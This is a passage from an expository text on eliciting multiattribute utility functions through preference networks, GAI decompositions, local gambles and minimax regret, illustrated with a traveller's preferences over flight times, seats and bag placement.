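The alternative is to rank all twelve flights and place ten of them with gambles. Twelve flights have 479,001,600 possible rankings, which gives a lower bound of 29 comparisons, but even the best method can need 30. Twelve is the shortest list for which this simple bound is too low. *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* (Stober and Weiß, 2022) traces the figure of 30 to a computer search by Wells in 1964.

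| | One attribute at a time | All twelve flights |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | at most 10 | at least 29 |
| Gambles | 2 | 10 |
| Result | local value functions, no trade-off weights | complete utility function |

The shorter interview leaves out the trade-off weights, and without them software can't determine whether the traveller would rather have a middle seat by day or a window seat overnight. If the lowest score in every row is 0, as in the flight table, the ranges of six rows are still unknown. One of them can serve as the unit, which leaves five numbers to find. Adding these to the two from the gambles makes the fair comparison seven numbers against ten, a much smaller reduction than two against ten.

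In larger problems the saving is greater, provided that each attribute has few parents. If every attribute has m values, one with k parents has mᵏ contexts. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, worked out the largest possible total for n attributes with at most k parents each. In a graph without cycles, at least one attribute has no parents, the next can have at most one, the next at most two, and so on up to k. The total is

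(1 + m + … + mᵏ⁻¹) + (n − k)mᵏ.

For ten attributes with three values each, this gives:

| Most parents per attribute | Contexts | Comparisons, at most | Gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| 1 | 28 | 84 | 28 |
| 2 | 76 | 228 | 76 |
| 3 | 202 | 606 | 202 |
| 4 | 526 | 1,578 | 526 |

All of these numbers are far below the 59,049 possible outcomes, and every comparison is as simple as one between two seats. But few travellers would answer 606 comparisons, let alone the 202 gambles. The small number of values and the fixed context make each question easier, but they don't limit the number of questions.

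### Using the ranking without the gambles

An interviewer who stopped after the rankings would know only that the aisle lies somewhere between 0 and 1 overnight. One could then treat every set of scores that fits the ranking as equally likely and take the average. This spaces the values evenly, so that the value in position r of d gets a score of

(d − r)/(d − 1).

Three seats get 1, 0.5 and 0, and five get 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.

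This works rather well for the traveller. The daytime score of 0.5 for the window is correct. The overnight score for the aisle should be 0.6, and the error lowers the utility of overnight flights with an aisle seat by 1 point, because the overnight seat row has a range of 10 points. If the weights stay the same, all twelve flights keep their places in the ranking.

Even spacing is less safe for choices between lotteries. Suppose she can have an aisle seat on an overnight flight for certain, or a ticket with an 85% chance of a window seat and a 15% chance of a middle seat, with her bag overhead in each case. The aisle seat is worth 9 and the ticket is worth 0.85 × 10 = 8.5, so she should take the aisle seat. With even spacing, the aisle seat is worth only 8, so the software would recommend the ticket.

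Sarabando and Dias (2010), in *Simple procedures of choice in multicriteria problems without precise information*, tested rules that use rankings of both values and weights. In simulations with computer-generated cases, new rules of this kind approximated choices based on precise numbers well. The model was additive, so no attribute had parents. This is decent evidence that rankings are often enough to pick an option, but it doesn't show whether people give accurate rankings.

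An error in a local value matters in proportion to the range π of its row. Gambles are therefore most useful for the rows with the widest ranges, and even spacing may be good enough for the rest. The 2001 procedure can't choose rows for gambles this way because it elicits all the local values before collecting any information about the weights.

### Finding the parents

Everything so far assumes that the interviewer knows which attributes are parents of which. Boutilier and colleagues thought users could supply this too, by answering questions about which attributes matter more and which preferences depend on which. In their 2001 paper, they expected this not to be "especially onerous". *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) also takes the structure of the model as given and leaves eliciting it to future work.

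Koriche and Zanuttini (2010) were less optimistic in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, where they wrote that the graph is generally not known in advance and that recommender systems may describe products with thousands of attributes, only a few of which matter to a given user.

Omitting a parent is worse than including an unnecessary one. If the traveller forgets that her seat preference depends on the flight time, the interviewer asks for a single ranking of seats. She might think of an overnight flight and rank the window first. The software would then offer her a daytime flight with a window seat and her bag under the seat in front, worth 17 points, when she could have had 23. If she instead names the airline, which has four values, as an extra parent, her rankings are correct but she has to rank the seats in eight contexts instead of two.

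Software can look for parents by asking the same question against different backgrounds. Suppose the traveller prefers the window to the aisle on an overnight flight with her bag under the seat, airline A and a hot meal, but prefers the aisle on a daytime flight with her bag overhead, airline B and a cold meal. At least one of these four attributes must be a parent of the seat. When the software changes the first background to airline B and a cold meal, she still prefers the window. She still does when it also moves the bag overhead. This background differs from the second one only in flight time, so flight time is a parent. Each question halves the number of attributes left to check, so finding a parent among n attributes takes about log₂ n questions.

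Koriche and Zanuttini combined this search with a different kind of question, in which the software presents a whole network and the user either approves it or gives a pair of outcomes that it ranks wrongly. For yes-or-no attributes, the number of these checks is at most the number of rankings in the network plus the number of arrows plus one. The method also needs at most log₂ n comparisons, rounded up, for each arrow. In one of their examples, a scientist books flights to conferences. The day she leaves affects whether she prefers a day or a night flight, and whether she flies by day or night affects which ticket class she wants and whether she wants a stopover. Her network has six rankings and three arrows among six attributes, so the method needs at most ten checks and nine comparisons.

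They proved that checks alone are not enough, because the number needed can grow faster than any polynomial. They also noted that the software could make the checks by watching what the user does. In another example, a household robot lays out an evening outfit, and its owner changes one item if she doesn't like it. Her correction shows the robot a pair of outfits that its network ranked wrongly.

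Alanazi and colleagues thought it unreasonable to expect online shoppers to check a whole network, and designed a method that uses only comparisons between outcomes that differ in one attribute. In the simplest case, every attribute has two values and at most one parent. The software asks about each attribute against two backgrounds that differ in every other attribute. If the answers agree, the attribute has no parent. If they differ, the software searches for the parent by halving. With n attributes and e arrows, this takes at most

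2n + e log₂ n

comparisons. For 16 attributes and 15 arrows that is 32 + 60 = 92. If the user could draw the graph herself, 31 comparisons would be enough to fill it in, so about two thirds of the questions go on finding the structure.

No method restricted to such comparisons can do much better. Alanazi and colleagues showed that the worst case requires at least 2n of them, or 32 here. With up to k parents per attribute, it requires at least n × 2ᵏ, which is 128 for 16 attributes with up to three parents each.

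These counts assume that the user always has a preference and reports it correctly. The scientist in the booking example, however, doesn't care about stopovers on a day flight. To allow for indifference, the software must ask each question in both directions, which doubles the bound for the simplest case. If the user is indifferent among all the values in a context, the local value function is undefined there, because the highest and lowest scores are equal and the rescaling would divide by zero. The interviewer can then set the range π to 0 and skip the gambles.

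Mistakes do more damage because one wrong answer during the halving can lead to the wrong parent. Alanazi and colleagues adapted their method to handle a limited number of wrong or missing answers. *Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from contradictory preferences* describes an algorithm for users who contradict themselves and reports tests on synthetic and real data.

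Sometimes software can't ask the user questions and has only a record of past choices. Dimopoulos, Michael and Athienitou (2009) proved in *Ceteris Paribus Preference Elicitation with Predictive Guarantees* that learning a network from a given set of comparisons is computationally intractable, even under several simplifying assumptions. They also found conditions on the comparisons under which an algorithm can learn the network and predict new preferences accurately. According to Alanazi and colleagues, that result covers comparisons between outcomes that differ in one attribute, if the number of parents is limited.

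All of these methods detect a parent by a change in the ranking. They can't find an attribute that brings the aisle seat's value closer to the window seat's but leaves the window preferred, as the traveller's bag does overnight. A graph learned from comparisons may therefore be correct and still omit an attribute that affects the gambles.

Herin, Perny and Sokolovska (2024), in *Learning GAI-Decomposable Utility Models for Multiattribute Decision Making*, used numerical ratings of whole options to learn which attributes belong together in a GAI model. In their example, a buyer prefers red for a Ferrari but blue for a Porsche, and black seats in a red car but white seats in a blue one. Their algorithm gives a weight to every possible group of attributes and penalizes the sum of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. Earlier methods assumed that the groups were known or contained only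 a few attributes.

The groups have no arrows, so they don't show which attribute is the parent. There are also over a million possible groups for 20 attributes. Utility can move between overlapping factors, so Herin and colleagues have to choose one way of dividing it. They require each factor to average zero over each of its attributes, whereas the flight table sets the lowest score in each row to 0, so one would have to convert their factors before reading local values from them.

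### When no choice of parents works

The 2001 paper gives an example of preferences that fit no UCP-network. They could describe a winter holiday with optional ski hire and an optional lift pass. Both are worth 9, skis alone 1, the pass alone 2 and neither 8, so each attribute would have to be a parent of the other.

Boutilier and colleagues mention that one could allow cycles in the graph. This would handle the skis and the pass, but not every utility function, and some cyclic graphs make no sense. Suppose a customer wanted skis exactly when she had a pass, but wanted a pass exactly when she had no skis. Starting with both, she would rather give up the pass, then give up the skis, then take the pass, and then take the skis, returning her to where she started. No utility function can represent these preferences, because her utility would have to increase at every step and still end at its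 starting value.

If the interviewer merges the two attributes instead, the customer ranks the four combinations from best to worst as both, neither, pass alone and skis alone, which takes at most five comparisons. Two gambles then place "neither" at (8 − 1)/(9 − 1) = 0.875 and "pass alone" at (2 − 1)/(9 − 1) = 0.125. Even spacing would give 0.67 and 0.33, so the gambles change the values more than they did for the seats.

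Merging two attributes with four values each produces one attribute with sixteen values. Stober and Weiß proved that ranking sixteen items can take 46 comparisons, and the merged attribute also needs 14 gambles. If one attribute could be the parent of the other instead, 25 comparisons and ten gambles would be enough. Many of the 46 comparisons would also be between options that differ in both attributes, like the choice between the two very different computers.

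## What must be held fixed in a local gamble

On an overnight flight, the traveller ranks the seats the same way wherever her bag goes, but her choices between lotteries over seats can depend on where it goes. Suppose she can choose between a guaranteed aisle seat and a ticket with a 70% chance of a window seat and a 30% chance of a middle seat. With her bag under the seat in front, the aisle seat is worth 6 and the ticket is worth 0.7 × 11 + 0.3 × 1 = 8, so she should take the ticket. With her bag overhead, the aisle seat is worth 9 and the ticket only 7, so she should take the aisle seat.

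An interviewer who followed the 2001 description would not mention the bag, because the description fixes only an attribute's parents and the bag is a child of the seat. Boutilier and colleagues wrote that the parents isolate an attribute from the rest of the network, and that this makes utilities much easier to assess. Fixing the parents is enough for ranking an attribute's values, but answers about gambles can also depend on its children.

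### One gamble with five answers

With the bag under the seat in front, the overnight flights with a window, aisle and middle seat have utilities of 11, 6 and 1. The traveller is therefore indifferent between the aisle and a lottery over the other two seats when the chance of the window is

(6 − 1)/(11 − 1) = 0.5.

With the bag overhead, the utilities are 10, 9 and 0, and the answer is

(9 − 0)/(10 − 0) = 0.9.

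Neither answer matches the aisle's entry of 0.6 in the normalized table, which comes from the seat scores of 10, 6 and 0 alone.

If the interviewer leaves out the bag, the answer depends on what the traveller happens to imagine. She might expect to put the bag wherever suits the seat she gets, or she might have no idea where it will end up. Each assumption gives a different number:

| Where the bag goes | Window | Aisle | Middle | Answer for the aisle |
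|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always under the seat | 11 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| In the worse place for the seat she gets | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| In either place with equal chance | 10.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| In the better place for the seat she gets | 11 | 9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Always overhead | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The entry of 0.6 corresponds to the strangest of these assumptions, that the bag is always in the worse place. The bag adds nothing to any of the three utilities only in that case, because the flight table gives the worse place a score of 0 for every seat. Hardly anyone would guess this assumption from a question about seats on an overnight flight.

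### Independence for values and for lotteries

The ranking is safe because the seat is preferentially independent of the bag once the flight time is fixed. A gamble needs the stronger condition of utility independence. A group of attributes X is utility independent of the others, Y, if for any two lotteries ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ over X and any two settings y₁ and y₂ of Y,

ℓ₁ with y₁ is at least as good as ℓ₂ with y₁ exactly when ℓ₁ with y₂ is at least as good as ℓ₂ with y₂.

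Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, arrived at this condition by generalizing an earlier one about attitudes to risk.

The difference between the two conditions is easy to see in the utilities. Preferential independence requires only that changing Y leaves the values of X in the same order. Utility independence requires the old and new utilities to lie on a straight line:

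u(x, y₂) = a + b · u(x, y₁), with b above 0.

The numbers a and b may depend on y₁ and y₂ but must be the same for every x. Going from y₁ to y₂ then changes only the zero and unit of the utility scale, so the indifference probability stays the same. Suppose that moving a traveller's bag from under the seat to overhead lowers the utility of the overnight window seat from 11 to 10 and the middle seat from 1 to 0. Only a = −1 and b = 1 fit both changes, and they would lower the aisle seat's utility from 6 to 5. It rises to 9 instead, so the condition fails.

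The two conditions are equivalent for attributes with only two values, as *CUI Networks* (Engel and Wellman, 2008) points out, because a straight line can pass through any two points. But these attributes need no gamble. The conditions are no longer equivalent at three values, which is where the 2001 procedure starts to use gambles.

Engel and Wellman give an example with three levels of health and three of wealth. For a rich person living in the city, top fitness is worth 12, good health 8 and sickness 5. For a poor person there, the same states are worth 3, 2 and 1. Both people rank the three states in the same order, but the rich person prefers an even chance of top fitness or sickness, worth 8.5, to good health for certain, while the poor person is indifferent.

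### How far off the answer can be

*Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* also discusses using models based on utility independence as approximations when the condition fails. Whether the approximation is acceptable depends on the size of the error, which we can calculate for a local gamble.

Let f(x) be the score of value x in its row of the table, with the worst value at 0 and the best at π. Let h(x) be the score that the child adds when the attribute has value x and the child stays at one chosen value. If the person is indifferent at p, then

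f(x) + h(x) = p · [π + h(best)] + (1 − p) · h(worst).

Rearranging gives the gap between her answer and the table entry:

p − f(x)/π = [h(x) − p · h(best) − (1 − p) · h(worst)] / π.

The numerator is the child's score with the sure value minus its expected score in the lottery. An overhead bag scores 3 on the aisle and 0 with the other seats, so the answer is 3/10 above the table entry of 0.6. A bag under the seat scores 0 on the aisle and 1 with the other seats, so the answer is 1/10 below it. The gap between the answer and the table entry is at most the spread of the child's scores divided by π. With several children, the bound uses the sum of their spreads.

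*GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation* (Gonzales and Perny, 2004) gives an example in which the gap between the table entry and the correct answers to the gamble is small. Its UCP-network is a chain of four attributes. The first has three values with scores of 0, 500 and 1,000, while the scores of its child range only from 0 to 100. The table entry for the middle value is 0.5, and the correct answers are 0.519, 0.467 and 0.505 for the three values of the child. The other two attributes don't affect these answers. Gonzales and Perny explain that a *ceteris paribus* statement gives the direction of a preference, but the probability in a gamble also depends on the strength of that preference.

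An error of 0.03 is probably smaller than the imprecision of most people's answers, but the traveller's errors of 0.1 and 0.3 are harder to ignore. Both examples satisfy the rule that parents outweigh their children, but that rule keeps only the order of the values fixed, not their spacing. The interviewer also can't use the formula to tell in advance which gambles are safe, because the weights aren't known yet.

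### Points that move between factors

The table's 0.6 is no truer than the other answers, since it depends on how the table divides points between seat and bag. The following versions of the table change only the aisle's scores, and they all give the same twelve utilities:

| Aisle, overnight | Aisle, daytime | Overhead bag on the aisle | Bag under the seat on the aisle | Local value of the aisle overnight |
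|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 11 | 0 | −3 | 0.9 |

We could give the aisle any overnight value between 0.2 and 1 and, by changing other amounts, still keep the seats in the right order in both rows.

In the first version, a bag under the seat scores 1 with every seat, so it has no effect on a gamble over seats, and the answer of 0.5 matches the table. In the last version, an overhead bag scores 0 with every seat, so the answer of 0.9 also matches. In the original version, no place for the bag gives it the same score with every seat, so no gamble with the bag in one fixed place gives 0.6.

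These shifts use the rewriting of two overlapping factors that Braziunas and Boutilier described. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2016) states the general rule, which goes back to Fishburn. Two GAI decompositions of the same utility function can differ in each factor by functions of the attributes it shares with other factors, plus a constant, as long as all the changes add up to zero. In a purely additive model, the factors share no attributes, so only the constants can change. Local gambles are safe there because adding a constant doesn't change the spacing of the values.

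### Factors from a reference outcome

Fishburn's solution was to build the factors from the utilities of whole outcomes, which don't change when points move. He chose one full outcome as a reference. Write t for the flight time, s for the seat and g for the bag, and let t⁰ and g⁰ be the reference values of flight time and bag. If u = f₁(t, s) + f₂(s, g), then

u(t, s, g⁰) = f₁(t, s) + f₂(s, g⁰)

u(t⁰, s, g) = f₁(t⁰, s) + f₂(s, g)

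u(t⁰, s, g⁰) = f₁(t⁰, s) + f₂(s, g⁰).

Adding the first two lines and subtracting the third leaves f₁(t, s) + f₂(s, g), which is the utility of the flight:

u(t, s, g) = u(t, s, g⁰) + u(t⁰, s, g) − u(t⁰, s, g⁰).

If the reference is an overnight flight in a middle seat with the bag overhead, a daytime flight in an aisle seat with the bag under the seat in front has the correct utility, 23 + 6 − 9 = 20.

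With more groups, the formula follows the inclusion-exclusion pattern. It adds, for each group, the utility of the outcome that has the original outcome's values in that group and reference values everywhere else. It then subtracts the corresponding utilities for the overlap of each pair of groups, adds those for each overlap of three, and so on.

Sorting the terms by group gives what Braziunas and Boutilier call the canonical decomposition. For the traveller, the first factor is u(t, s, g⁰) and the second is u(t⁰, s, g) − u(t⁰, s, g⁰):

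| | Window | Aisle | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Daytime | 16 | 23 | 12 |
| Change for a bag under the seat | +1 | −3 | +1 |

In the overnight row, the aisle is at 0.9. If the bag were under the seat in the reference outcome, the row would be 11, 6 and 1, and the aisle would be at 0.5. Each number is correct for its own reference outcome.

Braziunas later argued that a decomposition of this kind gives GAI factors a clear meaning, but Grabisch and Labreuche disagree. Their example is the utility function x₂ + x₁x₃ + max(x₁, x₂), with the groups {x₂}, {x₁, x₃} and {x₁, x₂} and a reference of 0 for every attribute. The canonical factors are then 2x₂, x₁(x₃ + 1) and −min(x₁, x₂). Raising any attribute never lowers the total utility, yet the third factor can only stay the same or fall. They also note that the factors depend on the order of the groups.

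Their objection applies to the factors, not to the answers to gambles. Suppose a person answers gambles over x₁ and x₂ with x₃ held at its reference value of 0. Her answers reflect x₂ + max(x₁, x₂), which never falls when either attribute rises. The local value function therefore describes her preferences correctly, although the factor that the software computes from it does not. An interviewer can show her the local value function but should not ask her to check the factor.

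Grabisch and Labreuche proved that if no term covers more than two attributes, some decomposition always has terms that rise and fall with the total utility. Their proof assumes that the order over each attribute's values never depends on the other attributes, so it does not apply to the traveller's preferences over seats.

*Directional decomposition of multiattribute utility functions* (Brafman and Engel, 2009) also uses reference values to define marginal and conditional utilities. These utilities follow additive versions of the chain rule and Bayes' rule for probabilities.

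### The conditioning set

A gamble question would always have a definite answer if every attribute not under study were fixed at its reference value. In a model with 26 attributes, however, the question would be very long. Braziunas and Boutilier worked out which attributes it can leave out.

If a group of attributes has its own factor, the group's conditioning set contains every outside attribute that shares a factor with an attribute in the group. In a car example from Boutilier's lecture slides, one factor covers colour and doors and another covers doors and power, so the conditioning set of the first group is power. An interviewer can ask about combinations of colour and doors once the customer knows that the car has, say, 280 horsepower.

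The theorem of Braziunas and Boutilier is that if the conditioning set stays at its reference values, the answer to a local gamble is the same for all settings of the remaining attributes. The proof splits the utility into two parts. Let x be the setting of the group and y the setting of the attributes that are in neither the group nor its conditioning set. The factors that share an attribute with the group contain only attributes from the group and its conditioning set, so their sum depends on x alone. Call it A(x). The other factors contain no attribute of the group, so their sum depends on y alone. Call it B(y). Indifference at p means that

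A(x) + B(y) = p · [A(best) + B(y)] + (1 − p) · [A(worst) + B(y)].

On the right, B(y) appears with weight p + (1 − p) = 1, so it cancels:

A(x) = p · A(best) + (1 − p) · A(worst).

Nothing in this equation depends on y, so the same p holds for every y.

For the traveller's group of flight time and seat, the conditioning set is the bag. With the bag overhead, the best combination is a daytime aisle seat (23) and the worst is an overnight middle seat (0). The other four have local values of 0.70 (daytime window), 0.52 (daytime middle), 0.43 (overnight window) and 0.39 (overnight aisle). The gambles for these values compare seats on different flights as well as on the same flight. The 2001 procedure needs only same-flight comparisons, because it holds the flight time fixed and varies only the seat.

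The proof also works for this narrower question. If only one attribute varies, only its own factor and those of its children matter. The interviewer must therefore fix its parents, its children and the children's other parents. Boutilier and colleagues had already singled out these attributes in 2001, because the same ones are involved in testing whether an attribute outweighs its children, but they didn't connect them with the gambles.

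The interviewer could correctly ask the traveller, "You are on an overnight flight and your bag is in the overhead locker. Would you rather have an aisle seat for certain, or a 60% chance of a window seat and a 40% chance of a middle seat?" If she had also told the interviewer about her meal, and the meal shared no factor with the seat, the interviewer could leave the meal unspecified and ask her to assume it is the same in every case.

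### Gambles over whole outcomes

Gonzales and Perny preferred to specify every attribute in every gamble. Their procedure uses a GAI network, a graph with one node for each group of attributes. Links connect groups that share attributes, and each link is labelled with the shared attributes. The traveller's network has two nodes, {flight time, seat} and {seat, bag}, connected by a link labelled "seat".

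The interviewer starts with a group at the edge of the network and finds its factor while holding the attributes outside the group at their reference values. The interviewer repeats the questions for each value of the shared attributes, then removes the group and moves on to the next. Each answer contains only one unknown because earlier answers determine the rest.

We can use the traveller's worst flight as the reference, with utility 0, and give utility 1 to a daytime middle seat with the bag overhead. She then compares an overnight window seat with her bag overhead to a lottery between these two flights, and should be indifferent when the chance of the better one is 10/12, or about 0.83. We use similar gambles to find the utilities of the daytime window, the overnight aisle and the daytime aisle. If a flight is better than both of the original prizes, it becomes the best prize and the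 daytime middle seat becomes the sure option. Three more gambles cover an overnight flight with the bag under the seat, one for each kind of seat. These seven answers determine all twelve utilities, including the trade-offs between attributes that local gambles leave undetermined.

The procedure is simplest when the network is a tree. If the groups form a ring, such as {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4, 1}, the analyst first merges them into {1, 2, 3} and {1, 3, 4}. With four values per attribute, this raises the number of table entries from 64 to 128, although some of the new entries can be derived from others.

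Gonzales and Perny argued that people should find gambles over full outcomes easy, because the outcomes in each gamble differ in only a few attributes. Braziunas and Boutilier replied that comparing full outcomes can be unmanageable with more than a handful of attributes. Neither pair tested their claim on people. In theory, full and shortened descriptions are equally sound if the model groups the attributes correctly, since the extra attributes can't change the answer. But if the model has missed a dependency, an answer about full outcomes is still correct for those outcomes, while the answer to a shortened question again depends on what the person imagined. The full description therefore seems the better choice for a problem with five or six attributes.

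### Networks built on utility independence

Engel and Wellman took a different approach and built the condition that gambles need into the graph. Their CUI networks rest on conditional utility independence, which is utility independence from some attributes while others stay fixed. If Y is utility independent of X given Z, then

u(X, Y, Z) = f(X, Z) + g(X, Z) · u(X⁰, Y, Z), with g above 0,

where X⁰ is a reference setting. This is the straight-line relation again, with a separate line for each setting of X and Z.

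The example with health and wealth also includes a choice between living in the city and in the countryside. For someone at top fitness, being rich, on a medium income or poor is worth 12, 6 and 3 in the city and 10, 6 and 4 in the countryside. Multiplying the city values by 2/3 and adding 2 gives the countryside values, so a gamble between rich and poor places medium income at 1/3 in either location. This holds even though the rich person prefers the city and the poor person prefers the countryside. Preferences over one attribute can therefore depend on a second attribute without affecting gambles over the second. Health does affect gambles over wealth, because medium income is at 1/2 for a sick person.

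CUI networks can be smaller than models based on sums. Engel and Wellman describe a company choosing procurement software by nine features. An additive decomposition would need a term covering at least six features, but their network never needs a function of more than four. If each feature has five grades, the largest table has 625 combinations instead of at least 15,625. However, a CUI network needs two functions for each feature.

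In exchange, someone has to recognize the independence conditions, which often cover several attributes at once. Engel and Wellman worked them out from their knowledge of the software and suggested that experts could supply such structures for other users. Even with a CUI network, the interviewer still has to hold an attribute's children and all its ancestors fixed to make gambles over it independent of everything else. For the traveller, the seat is not utility independent of the bag at a given flight time, so the question would still have to specify the bag.

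### When fixing the parents is enough

The 2001 instructions work as written for an attribute with no children. For example, if the traveller had five possible places for her bag, the interviewer could use gambles to value the middle three after fixing only the seat. The instructions also work when the children change the utilities linearly, and they are approximately right when the children matter little compared with the attribute. In other cases, Boutilier's later advice to students applies, that with a GAI model one "cannot rely on purely local queries".

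Fixing the extra attributes adds no gambles, since the traveller still has one seat to place for each flight time. She should assume the same bag place for both flight times, because answers based on different bag places may not fit any single table.

However, each question becomes longer. If an attribute has two parents and three children, and each child has one other parent, the respondent must keep nine attributes in mind. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* cites research that puts the limit for meaningful comparisons at five or six attributes. Braziunas and Boutilier illustrate their conditioning sets with a model of seven attributes in five groups. For the group they discuss, the question involves four attributes, but for two of the other groups it involves all seven. Local gambles are therefore short only if each attribute shares factors with few others.

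The software also has to store the answers in a table that matches the question. If the traveller answers 0.9 with her bag overhead, the matching table scores an overhead bag on the aisle at 0 and a bag under the seat at −3. The 2001 model allows for this through the additive weight σ, which would be −3 in that row. If the software kept the original bag scores, it would value an overnight aisle seat with the bag overhead at 9 + 3 = 12 and the window at 10, and rank the two seats in the wrong order.

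Braziunas and Boutilier tested local questions on the car-rental problem, with 26 attributes and 13 factors. They asked whether the customer preferred a combination to a lottery with a stated probability, so she never had to name a probability herself. They assumed that the anchors' values on the common scale were known. When the software chose questions by their expected benefit, 50 answers cut the loss from a wrong recommendation by at least half. With questions about randomly chosen combinations, even 100 answers cut it by no more than 20%. The customers were simulated, and their answers came from randomly generated utility functions. The experiment therefore shows that a computer can choose such questions quickly and well, but it doesn't test whether real customers remember which attributes to hold fixed.

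## Putting the local scales on one common scale

Every local value function runs from 0 to 1, however much the attribute matters. The best seat on an overnight flight scores 1, and so does the better place for a bag beside a window seat, although in the flight table the choice of seat has a range of 10 points and the choice of bag place has a range of 1. If we simply added the local values, an overnight window seat with the bag overhead would get 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. An overnight middle seat with the bag under the seat in front would also get 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, but the traveller's utilities for these two flights are 10 and 1.

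Adding can also reverse her preferences. An overnight aisle seat with the bag overhead gets 0 + 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, and a daytime middle seat with the bag overhead gets 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, but she values the first at 9 and the second at 12. To avoid such mistakes, the interviewer has to find out where the two ends of each local scale lie on the scale for whole flights.

### The scaling formula

Once a question about seats fixes the flight time and the bag, its prizes are whole flights. Suppose the traveller is on an overnight flight with her bag under the seat in front, and is indifferent between the aisle and an even chance of the window or the middle seat. If her best flight has utility 1 and her worst 0, the two prizes have utilities 11/23 and 1/23. For a local value v, the equation for indifference in a standard gamble rearranges to

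u = worst anchor + v × (best anchor − worst anchor).

With v = 0.5, the overnight aisle seat with the bag under the seat in front has utility 1/23 + 0.5 × 10/23 = 6/23, which matches the 6 points in the table of flights. With the bag overhead, v is 0.9 and the anchors are 10/23 and 0, so the utility is 0.9 × 10/23 = 9/23.

This is the same arithmetic as in the chained gamble that valued a day-long seizure, and errors in the answers can build up in the same way. The interviewer can find the anchors with gambles over whole flights. For example, the traveller should be indifferent between the overnight window seat with her bag under the seat in front and a gamble that gives an 11/23 (48%) chance of her best flight and her worst flight otherwise. Local gambles were meant to spare her questions about whole flights, so the number of such questions that remain matters.

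### At most two global values per factor

The flight table has six rows and therefore twelve ends. Braziunas and Boutilier need only two anchor values per factor, because their local gambles compare combinations from different rows of the same factor. The traveller's factors are {flight time, seat} and {seat, bag}. With her worst flight as the reference outcome, the anchors are:

| Factor | Held fixed | Best anchor | Worst anchor |
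|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time and seat | bag overhead | daytime, aisle: 1 | overnight, middle: 0 |
| Seat and bag | overnight flight | window, bag under seat: 11/23 | middle, bag overhead: 0 |

Two values are enough because Fishburn's formula computes the utility of any flight from the utilities of three others. The first of these flights has the reference bag place and lies between the anchors of the first factor. The other two have the reference flight time and lie between the anchors of the second. A local value and a pair of anchors therefore determine each term. For a daytime aisle seat with the bag under the seat in front, the first term is 1. On the second scale, the aisle seat has value 6/11 with the bag under the seat and 9/11 with the bag overhead, so moving the bag changes the utility by 11/23 × (6/11 − 9/11) = −3/23. The total is 20/23, which is the correct utility.

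With m factors, the interviewer needs at most 2m anchor values. If the reference is the worst outcome, it is also the worst anchor of every factor, so only m values remain. The traveller needs just one, 11/23, because the best anchor of her first factor is also her best flight. Braziunas and Boutilier used a car-rental model with 13 factors, so at most 26 of its 378 utility numbers require questions about whole cars.

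Overlapping factors can reduce the number further. The overnight window seat with the bag overhead appears on both of the traveller's scales, at 10/23 on the first and 10/11 on the second, so the missing anchor must be (10/23) ÷ (10/11) = 11/23. An interviewer can still ask for it to check the local answers. This shortcut isn't available in an additive model, because the factors share no attributes.

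Sometimes no scaling is necessary. In their 2006 work on houses and rental cars, Boutilier and colleagues pointed out that the factors already share a unit if each score is the amount the customer would pay for that combination.

### Leaving the weights uncertain

Boutilier and colleagues' 2001 procedure doesn't try to find the exact weights. It relies on the fact that the utility of every outcome is linear in the weights, and so is the expected utility of every action, such as buying a ticket that leaves the seat to chance.

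Some limits on the weights are known before the user answers any questions. The rule that parents outweigh their children gives a set of linear inequalities, and the user can supply loose upper and lower bounds. Each answer then adds another inequality. For instance, if she prefers one action to another, the expected utility of the first must be at least as high as that of the second.

The regret of an action is the utility the user loses by taking it instead of the best one available. Its maximum regret is the largest such loss for any weights that fit her answers. To find it, the software compares the action with each rival and searches for the weights that put the rival furthest ahead. Each search is a linear program, which maximizes a linear function under linear constraints and which computers solve quickly. With n actions, the software solves n(n − 1) of these programs, one for each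 ordered pair. It then recommends the action with the smallest maximum regret.

### A choice between two tickets

Suppose the traveller can buy a daytime flight in a middle seat or an overnight flight in an aisle seat, with her bag overhead either way. Let a be the range of the flight-time row and b the range of the overnight seat row. In the version of the table that matches gambles with the bag overhead, the daytime ticket is worth a and the overnight ticket is worth 0.9b. Her actual weights are a = 12 and b = 10, so the tickets are worth 12 and 9 points. The software can only place a between 8 and 16 and b between 5 and 13.

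The daytime ticket does worst at a = 8 and b = 13, when it is 0.9 × 13 − 8 = 3.7 points behind. The overnight ticket does worst at a = 16 and b = 5, when it is 16 − 0.9 × 5 = 11.5 points behind. For now the software would recommend the daytime ticket, with a maximum regret of 3.7.

The solution of the linear program also indicates which limits matter. Raising the lower limit on a by 1 point would reduce the daytime ticket's maximum regret by 1, and lowering the upper limit on b by 1 point would reduce it by 0.9. But the software can't know in advance which way an answer will go. Boutilier and colleagues therefore proposed judging a question by the less helpful answer. Three possible questions leave the following maximum regret for the recommended ticket:

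| Question | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Is a at least 11? | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Is b at least 11? | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Is a at least as large as b? | 0 | 1.3 |

The third question is the best, because it guarantees a reduction from 3.7 to at most 1.3. It is also the easiest to put into words. The utility of a daytime middle seat with the bag overhead is a, and that of an overnight window seat with the bag overhead is b, so the interviewer can ask which of these two flights she prefers. She prefers the daytime flight, so the daytime ticket is better for all remaining weights. The software can stop, although neither weight is known precisely.

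Stopping when no question seems worth asking can end the procedure too early. If only the first two questions were available, neither alone would guarantee an improvement, so the procedure would stop with a maximum regret of 3.7. Asking both would reduce it to 1.9 or less. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledged this drawback of choosing one question at a time.

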